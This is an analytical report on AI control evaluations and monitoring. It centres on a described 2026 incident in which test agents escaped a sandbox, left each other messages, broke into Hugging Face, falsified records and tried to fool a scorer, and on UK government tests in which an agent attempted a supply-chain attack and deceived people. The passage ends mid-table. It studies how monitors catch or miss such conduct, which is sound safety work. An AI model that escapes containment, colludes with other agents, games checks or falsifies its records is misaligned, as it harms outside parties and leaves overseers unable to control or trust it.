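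The formula uses the share of harmful runs that are monitored, while companies know the share of all runs that are monitored. The two are equal only if harmful runs are as common among unmonitored runs as among monitored ones. Suppose a company has a million runs, of which 1,000 are unmonitored and 100 are harmful. If the harmful runs are spread evenly, the monitor will probably cover all 100. If 50 of them are among the unmonitored 1,000, it covers only half, although its overall coverage is still 99.9 per cent. This could happen by accident, if custom set-ups also tend to have looser permissions, or because an agent looked for an unmonitored place to act.

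A rogue deployment makes the problem worse. The monitor may check the run in which an agent starts its copies, but if the copies run outside monitoring, that first run is the monitor's only chance to raise an alarm, however long the copies keep working.

Anthropic's monitoring coverage was still incomplete months after METR's assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes extending its offline monitoring, which checks records after the event, to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's risk assessment from the same month, lists a disclosed case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted, so even a monitor with a perfect catch rate would not have flagged their actions.

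### Catch rates from artificial scenarios

BestHub also reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught over 80 per cent of cases in artificial scenarios. The figure is second-hand, and multiplying it by OpenAI's coverage would give a number that applies to neither company.

Artificial scenarios let developers calculate a monitor's catch rate. In real use, they can count the harmful runs the monitor caught but not the ones it missed. If they write 100 harmful runs themselves and feed them to the monitor, they know how many it should find. 80,000 Hours suggests that planted cases can also help when a company uses a model to monitor copies of itself, because a model that was covering for its copies might fail to flag the planted cases. The test works only if the monitor can't distinguish planted cases from real ones.

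The planted runs may be easier to catch than real ones because someone has to imagine the harm in advance. A scenario about stealing a model's weights may look nothing like an agent quietly using the wrong model because its account is empty, and most of what METR found was closer to the second example. The monitor's developers may also have improved it using similar scenarios, which would raise its score without making it much better at recognising anything new.

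However, real misbehaviour can also be clumsier than an expert's carefully designed scenario. IT Brief UK describes an agent at OpenAI that tried to disguise suspicious content and build it in pieces so that no single step looked wrong, but then gave up and switched to a permitted approach. The wording of its instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and changing the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. A catch rate measured on determined saboteurs might underestimate how often a monitor would catch agents like this one, or overestimate it if the monitor judges each small step separately.

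In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that it knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. It claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from a model that is misaligned everywhere without anybody having noticed. That second case is the closest to what a control evaluation assumes. Like METR, Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and it lists the possibility that it has underestimated them among the limitations.

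### After the pilot

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of assessments, which runs to 22 September 2026, includes no second edition, but does include a brief investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR's other work that autumn was narrower than the pilot. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August claims on METR's behalf, using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

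In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

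METR's verdict on robust deployments therefore still describes the agents of early 2026, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Poor stealth and judgement held agents back in the pilot, and these need not improve at the same pace as research ability. But a company that still relies on those weaknesses for protection would need to test for them again in the agents it runs now.

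## The Hugging Face breach: which alarms sounded and what followed

METR's assessment did not establish how long agents could act without permission before anyone went looking for them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents had been able to access the internet for 11 days when OpenAI began shutting them down. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in, but each time the agents continued or resumed within days.

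### A hacking test with most safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the test without the cyber classifiers it uses for customers because it wanted to know the most its models could do. The agents also lacked two other safeguards from OpenAI's products: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

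Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but the copies in the test had fewer safeguards than the commercial version. The other, a research model of similar size, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

OpenAI was therefore relying mainly on the sandbox and on general security monitoring of its network. The agents had no direct connection to the internet. They could fetch software from a package server, an internal machine that downloads programs from the internet and keeps copies, and they got out through this server.

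According to OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors reading the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents. It did not run them on these evaluations, so agents whose task was to hack were among those the monitors did not cover.

### What the agents reached

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network, databases and staff messaging system. They went from access to a single server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

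The agents did far less harm than their access allowed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's technical timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the whole intrusion to the agents' efforts to do well in the test. If so, their narrow aim limited the damage more than any safeguard did, since an agent trying to destroy data could have used the same credentials.

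### From the first message to the last alert

The main events, with dates in Coordinated Universal Time, were these:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving messages for one another on the package server | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access |
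| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the package server | – |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, and staff let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Staff found the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | – | Staff rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | – |
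| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research servers | A security tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the runs |
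| 20 July | – | The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same agents |

OpenAI received its first security alert on 27 June, 22 days before the 19 July alert that led to containment. The delay was 11 days if counted from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. That start date is generous to OpenAI, because agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, 54 days before the final alert. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and another on 5 July came six days before it, so acting on either could have prevented the break-in.

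### Three chances to stop earlier

The first message came from an agent whose task had left out a file it needed. The agent wrote a note on the package server asking any other agent to upload the file, and within a day others were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw this activity in late May, but does not say what the team did about it. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board.

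Late May may have been the best time to close the agents' route to the internet. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew up a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. It dates the start of training for a new, highly persistent model to 11 June, 16 days after agents first reached the internet. This was apparently the model that later led the break-in. OpenAI confirms that it trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were both open, and that training rewarded some agents for using improvised channels. Closing the route in May might have kept the model from learning to look for one. By the time staff were closing routes in July, agents had already learned to look for them.

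The alert of 27 June was accurate. A security tool detected scanning on the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Tracing the scan to a hacking test may have made it look harmless, since agents in such a test are supposed to scan networks. If so, the staff understood what the agents were doing but wrongly judged it to be within scope. Too many false alarms could also have contributed, but OpenAI does not publish how many alerts the team was handling.

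The third chance came when the package server failed late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and to add-ons that let the agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. On 6 July they reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the software. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect.

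The repair of the damaged server was fast and competent, but OpenAI then restarted its cyber evaluations without addressing the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, agents were using it to reach the internet again, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

The people who responded on 27 June had seen the message board, but its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge on 5 July. If those leaders had connected the outage with the two earlier sightings, they would have had evidence that agents had repeatedly got around their limits over six weeks. Without that evidence, they could reasonably think they were dealing with one software flaw.

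### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security records and pick out real threats. The company says it discovered the break-in by correlating several of these signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes the company's later, more detailed report. According to that summary, however, several layers of security had produced signals, but the alerts did not get high enough priority and nobody put them together while the attack was developing. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face correlated the signals late.

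The first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server came early on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last recorded action, on the afternoon of 13 July. By then the security team had cut the agents' network access. The 11th was a Saturday, and among other improvements, Hugging Face later made sure that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's three security alerts also fell on weekends, though OpenAI does not cite staffing as a cause.

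Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI, but it could only remove the agents' access, not stop them, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents continued to target OpenAI's own systems for another six days.

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had used a machine outside both companies as a base. During the response, the investigators retrieved logs from it, which they then matched against the platform's own records. They also had to decode much of the material because the agents had disguised it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding revealed.

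Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to the company's account as reported by Fortune (2026). Failed attempts still leave records, so the defenders had plenty of evidence to examine. A monitor that flagged just 1 per cent of the actions would have produced about 176 alarms. Even a very low catch rate per action could have exposed this attack, provided that somebody read the alarms together and treated them as urgent.

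Hugging Face's own AI agents analysed the logs in hours rather than the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Such safeguards had been off for the agents that broke in. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

The total of 17,600 is a minimum because it includes only what the investigators recovered. They also described a single agent, but an outside review later found that hundreds had taken part.

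### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's final alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts belonging to the package server, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five hours and 34 minutes between, the agents did some of their most serious damage inside OpenAI:

- At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets.
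- At 15:59 they took full control of an underlying server.
- At 16:48 they created another administrator account, which staff deleted eight hours later.

The 956 secrets included credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report any interference with the tool, but most control tests assume that an agent cannot get this close to the system that records its actions. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Shutting down every copy of the research model and related models took until 29 July.

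OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to discover what its agents had done. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. The companies had been in touch on 17 July, when OpenAI enquired as a customer, but neither had linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents. Neither has said whether Hugging Face had found the server name by 17 July.

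### Scoring the alarms

An evaluator could score OpenAI's detection over these two months by counting each main episode as one harmful item and also counting the team that saw the messages in May as a monitor.

| Episode | Score for OpenAI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access, late May | Caught | The agents kept using both |
| Network scan, 27 June | Caught | The run continued |
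| Compromise of the package server, 26 June to 5 July | Caught after nine days | Evaluations resumed two days later |
| Internet access and the Hugging Face break-in, 8 to 13 July | Missed | Hugging Face cut off access, but the agents kept running |
| Attack on OpenAI's research servers, 19 July | Caught | Staff stopped the runs |

Four of the five episodes were caught, but only one of the five led to a lasting stop. A control evaluation that assumed an immediate and correct response to each catch would have counted all four as successes.

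Five episodes are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and the rate depends on how one counts them. It is 100 per cent if the whole affair counts as one attack, since OpenAI caught it, but probably much lower if each agent's run counts separately, because an alert about a shared server does not identify each agent that misused it. The counting method does not affect how long the agents stayed active.

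Staff investigated all three security alerts, so the usual overwork explanation, that alerts sat unopened in a queue, does not fit. In June they misjudged what they found, and in July they fixed the server but left the cause in place. A monitor with a higher catch rate would have helped between 8 and 13 July, when OpenAI had no alert, but it would not have changed either of those decisions.

### Where the accounts differ

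OpenAI's description of its own role changed over five weeks. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which readers could take to mean that it had caught the break-in at Hugging Face. The August report makes clear that the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and that staff saw no link to Hugging Face at the time. Willison's chronology of the Black Hat talk omits the sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June. The August report includes both and concedes that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post published the same day says they "should have".

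Press reports based on the August documents are harsher, mostly with good reason. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team did know, though OpenAI maintains that the leaders who later needed the information did not have it. That distinction matters little when a company has to stop its agents, because what one team knows is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act.

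In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) blames inadequate monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That explanation fits the days of the break-in, but the security team did receive alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so better monitoring would not have been enough.

Two employees emailed OpenAI executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a later New York Times investigation, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the releases on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI takes all security concerns seriously and has channels for reporting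 them. The newspaper saw the emails, but the claim that nothing changed rests on workers who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's August report does not mention the warnings. If the story is accurate, executives knew about the gap in monitoring before the agents used it.

The two companies' records also disagree in places. According to noze, Hugging Face's records show the agents running commands with full privileges on the outside machine from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI's list the first confirmed case at 11:34. That gap of seven and a half hours is small compared with the 11-day delay, but it would be a serious problem for a company trying to measure its response in minutes.

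OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. It also had METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour, but Forlini reports that it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June and the repair of 5 July. More details may come from law enforcement. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for them, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

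## How 1,200 agents behaved and whether monitors would have caught them

OpenAI's security alerts showed which servers and accounts the agents had misused, but not what the agents were trying to achieve. Finding that out required reading the agents' chains of thought and their messages to each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, did this for about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The findings test several assumptions behind control evaluations. They also help readers judge OpenAI's claims that safeguards missing from the July test would have exposed or prevented the attack.

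### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and chain of thought. They used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work.

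On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They warned that this set seemed to contain a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30 per cent. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and almost all the rest to an agent in the set. The final data therefore seem close to complete for 7 to 13 July.

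Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies but were not confident that they would have spotted any. Figures that depend on the model's judgement, including the count of 700 attackers, are therefore rougher than counts from simple text searches, such as the number of messages.

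The investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance. They did not include whether OpenAI's current or planned safeguards would work, so the findings do not confirm any of its claims about monitoring. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. The investigators believe that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. METR had proposed a much broader investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted outside experts to run the models themselves and search their training data, which could take weeks or months.

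### An attack on a check that did not exist

Each ExploitGym task gives the agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which proves the break-in worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out the hidden data for any task without breaking in. They could have submitted it for full marks.

The agents held back because they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, but much of what the agents did next, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around one.

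Hugging Face hosts records of other models' attempts at similar tests, and the agents were trying to find clues there. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents did. Each agent could be labelled with more than one motive.

| Motive the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
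| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or machines that all the agents could use | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents mainly sought the scorer, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or earlier attempts, though the investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI describes the agents more simply as looking for solutions online. The two accounts are compatible because most agents sought both the scorer and solutions.

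### What the agents wrote about their scope

The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. The investigators looked for such remarks in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that many agents understood the limit but not to estimate what share did.

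A few agents held back. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

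Even the agents with doubts did not warn the defenders. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. Others raised the problem on the message board. No agent seems to have looked for a way to report, though a single report might have been enough in July. A company could easily give its agents a channel for reports.

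### Tasks that no model had solved

Impossible tasks were one reason so many agents started looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, or at least 269, cannot be solved using the intended flaw. If that is right, models had already given correct answers to at least 70 of those tasks, presumably by some other route.

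Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the message board, and some could reason for far longer than its products allow. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task keeps working, which gives it more time to find the board. Running the same test without the impossible tasks would help show which matters more, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

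Training had already rewarded agents for getting round such obstacles. OpenAI describes an agent that had to make a social media post show a particular update time, although its interface couldn't set one. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Agents may therefore have learned it from impossible tasks, as well as resorting to it when they faced such tasks in July.

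This makes the base rate hard to estimate. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them. Among agents already on the message board, the rate was over 90 per cent. A company that measured misbehaviour on solvable tasks, with no other agents within reach, would probably have found a much lower rate than either.

### Agents that worked together

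Control evaluations commonly assume that an agent acts alone. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later a way to make the company's servers disclose files, and it shared both. When other agents confirmed that the second discovery worked, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours, over 90 per cent were. If agents share what works, one of them needs to get past the monitor only once before many others can use the same method.

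The cooperation also outlasted individual runs. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with more time left. The newcomer sent about 10 per cent of the board's assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. A monitor that looked only for agents cheating on their own tasks could have missed these agents.

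Much of this was clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work and impersonated each other by accident, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

A large group of attackers is easier to detect than to stop. Suppose a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of catching each attacker, independently of the others. With 700 attackers, the chance of at least one alarm is 99.9 per cent. But if staff stop only the runs it flags, they remove about seven agents and leave 693, which still have everything the seven had shared. The alarm is much more useful if it leads staff to stop the whole evaluation, but a test with a single agent cannot measure whether they would.

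Luck seems to have limited the July attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs but could not identify it. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

### Records that the agents had altered

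Agents falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But an altered record can also mislead a person or a monitor, whatever the agent's reason.

The investigators' first AI search for deception missed these cases, which were found only during the last visit. A dedicated search then found 96 affected transcripts but missed several that the investigators already knew about. The 7 per cent figure is therefore probably too low, and skilful falsification would be the hardest to find.

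OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scoring programs and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts it gave the investigators. The monitors might use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Until OpenAI does, it would be unwise to assume that its monitors always get an accurate record of what an agent did.

The chains of thought look more trustworthy. The investigators searched for agents disguising their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, and many agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive it. They may have been this open because they did not expect anything that judged them to read their reasoning. One possible reason for that expectation is that OpenAI generally tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their chains of thought.

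### Harms that nobody had listed

Notes that agents left for each other on a package server were among the earliest warning signs. Any list of harms for a hacking test would include escaping the sandbox and attacking another company, but it would be less likely to include such notes, or agents giving up their own marks to benefit strangers. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

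The investigators had to extend their list of searches as they learned more. They designed eight on their second visit and added four on the third, including the one for altered records. A monitor with a fixed list could not have added searches later.

A broad rule, such as flagging every attempt to reach a system outside the assigned target, would have covered most of what happened without anyone having to predict it. It would probably raise more false alarms, because agents routinely use shared servers for legitimate reasons.

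### Would staff have had a day's warning?

OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because over 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours and described their plans in plain language. Even a monitor with only a 5 per cent chance of catching each agent would have had a 92 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm, if its misses were independent.

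But OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight, because it revised and expanded the monitor after the incident and then tested it on the same incident. The company also says it used hindsight to make its reviews of past runs better at recognising this behaviour, but it doesn't say whether it improved the live monitor in the same way. A fairer test would use a version of the monitor from before July, or an incident that the monitor's developers had never seen.

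OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, which matters a great deal because agents in this test are supposed to think about breaking into things. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of 20,000 harmless runs, the security team would receive 100 false alarms from this one evaluation. The genuine alert might also have arrived late, since "more than a day" before the first disclosure of files from a Hugging Face server could still be two days after the agents regained internet access. Paging the security team would not have guaranteed a response either, as the alert of 27 June showed.

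The agents would presumably have behaved the same way under a monitor they did not know about, until somebody stopped them. If they had expected a monitor to read their chains of thought, they might have hidden their plans. They believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions, and many tried to fool it instead of following the rules. The claim is therefore more convincing for July's agents than for later models that have learned about such monitors.

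Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) casts doubt on whether chain-of-thought monitoring is an effective defence at all, citing Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or missing key details. Comparing that analysis to monitoring is only partly fair, since reconstructing a week of activity by 1,200 agents is much harder than noticing that one of them plans to break into a company. The deception search that missed the altered records is better evidence for Fortune's view, because searching transcripts for deception is very close to what a monitor does.

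### Automatic review of risky actions

The second model that reviews risky actions is an option in OpenAI's coding product Codex. It checks actions that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user to confirm. In what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions" in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI does not say how many runs there were or how it chose them.

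The exact meaning of "most" makes a big difference. Suppose an attack takes five dangerous actions, the reviewer blocks any action it flags, and its misses are independent. If it flags 80 per cent of dangerous actions, a single attempt succeeds about 0.03 per cent of the time. If 700 agents make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20 per cent, and one success would have been enough for the agents to share. If the reviewer flags only 60 per cent of dangerous actions, which is still most of them, that chance rises to 99.9 per cent.

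Hindsight is less of a concern here because the reviewer was already in use with customers. But OpenAI may have known which actions turned out to matter when it decided what counted as dangerous. OpenAI again reports no false-positive rate. In a hacking test, a reviewer has to let the agent attack its assigned target and block attacks on anything else. A reviewer that flagged every attack would score very well on dangerous actions but make the test impossible. OpenAI's cyber classifiers have this problem. The company says they would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but that includes the work it wanted them to do.

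The experiments also used recordings of agents that had no reviewer, so they cannot show what an agent would have done after its first blocked action. It might have given up, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and these agents rarely gave up on a task. They might also have done a good deal without going through the reviewer. In May, for example, agents built their first message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them, so leaving a note may not have needed extra permission.

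### A hundredfold reduction

The third claim concerns propensity, measured as how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI created this evaluation after the incident. When the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding program from OpenAI's products, the rate "can drop" to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. The report attributes this drop to ChatGPT's instructions and program in one place and to Codex's in another.

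The figure of under 1 per cent is relative to the number of cases under the old settings, not the total number of runs. For example, if agents compromised outside systems in 1,000 of 20,000 runs under the old settings, they would do so in fewer than 10 of 20,000 under the new ones. That is a large improvement for agents that work separately, but it may be smaller for agents that can exchange messages, since in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. OpenAI does not report whether the new evaluation gave agents any way to communicate.

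One advantage of this result over the other two is that agents apparently worked under the new settings, so their behaviour could change in response. They may also have recognised the evaluation as a test, or taken the instruction to stay within bounds as a hint that somebody was checking. It is unclear which model OpenAI tested. OpenAI stopped running the research model in late July, so the result may not apply to the model that did most of the damage.

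Changing an agent's instructions raises no false alarms, but it can make the agent too cautious to do legitimate work. OpenAI does not say how many ExploitGym tasks its agents still solved under the product settings, and an agent that had stopped trying would also have a very low rate.

### How far the test resembled OpenAI's products

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also notes that safeguards were missing and that the research model was unreleased. These are good reasons not to expect 90 per cent of customers' agents to join an attack.

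But about 5 per cent of the agents involved were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers do use, and one of these ran its own code on a Hugging Face server. Impossible tasks are also common. OpenAI says technical faults and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. A customer's agent can just as easily run into a missing file or a broken login.

The July setting was much closer to OpenAI's other tests of its models' cyber security abilities, which also run without the cyber classifiers. In such a test, strict instructions and blocked actions could make a model look less capable than it is. A chain-of-thought monitor does not intervene, so OpenAI can leave it on without affecting the result, at least while the agents do not know it is there.

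## UK government tests in which agents left their scope

UK AISI also tests models' hacking skills without cyber classifiers, and in late July 2026 it gave the agents open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations. A red team in a control evaluation would have told the agents to attack outsiders, but nobody did so here, so the runs are a rare measurement of how often agents leave their scope unprompted. In September, AISI published results from a simulation that put one newer model and two older ones in a similar situation.

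### Seven models on two cyber ranges

The July test used seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

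AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It ran them in virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not need to escape, because AISI had given them the access they misused.

Warnings came on 21 July, four days before the runs began. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and AISI published a study, described in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), in which every model sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests. AISI defined cheating as going out of scope, or doing something expressly forbidden, to complete a task. AISI has since conceded that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

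### An attempt on an open-source project

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

That agent mistook two real software developers for part of its target because of coincidental matches online. It then tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, a supply-chain attack that would reach everyone who installed the software. The agent invented people to vouch for the change and contacted real people to persuade them to run the code. When a GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then put in a different malicious version and claimed to have fixed an accident.

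The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had dealt with.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside services, and made attack code on its test machine reachable from the internet. AISI judged that the task required none of these actions. The attack code did not work.

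### Rates from a handful of events

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. That gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Rates that fit the result |
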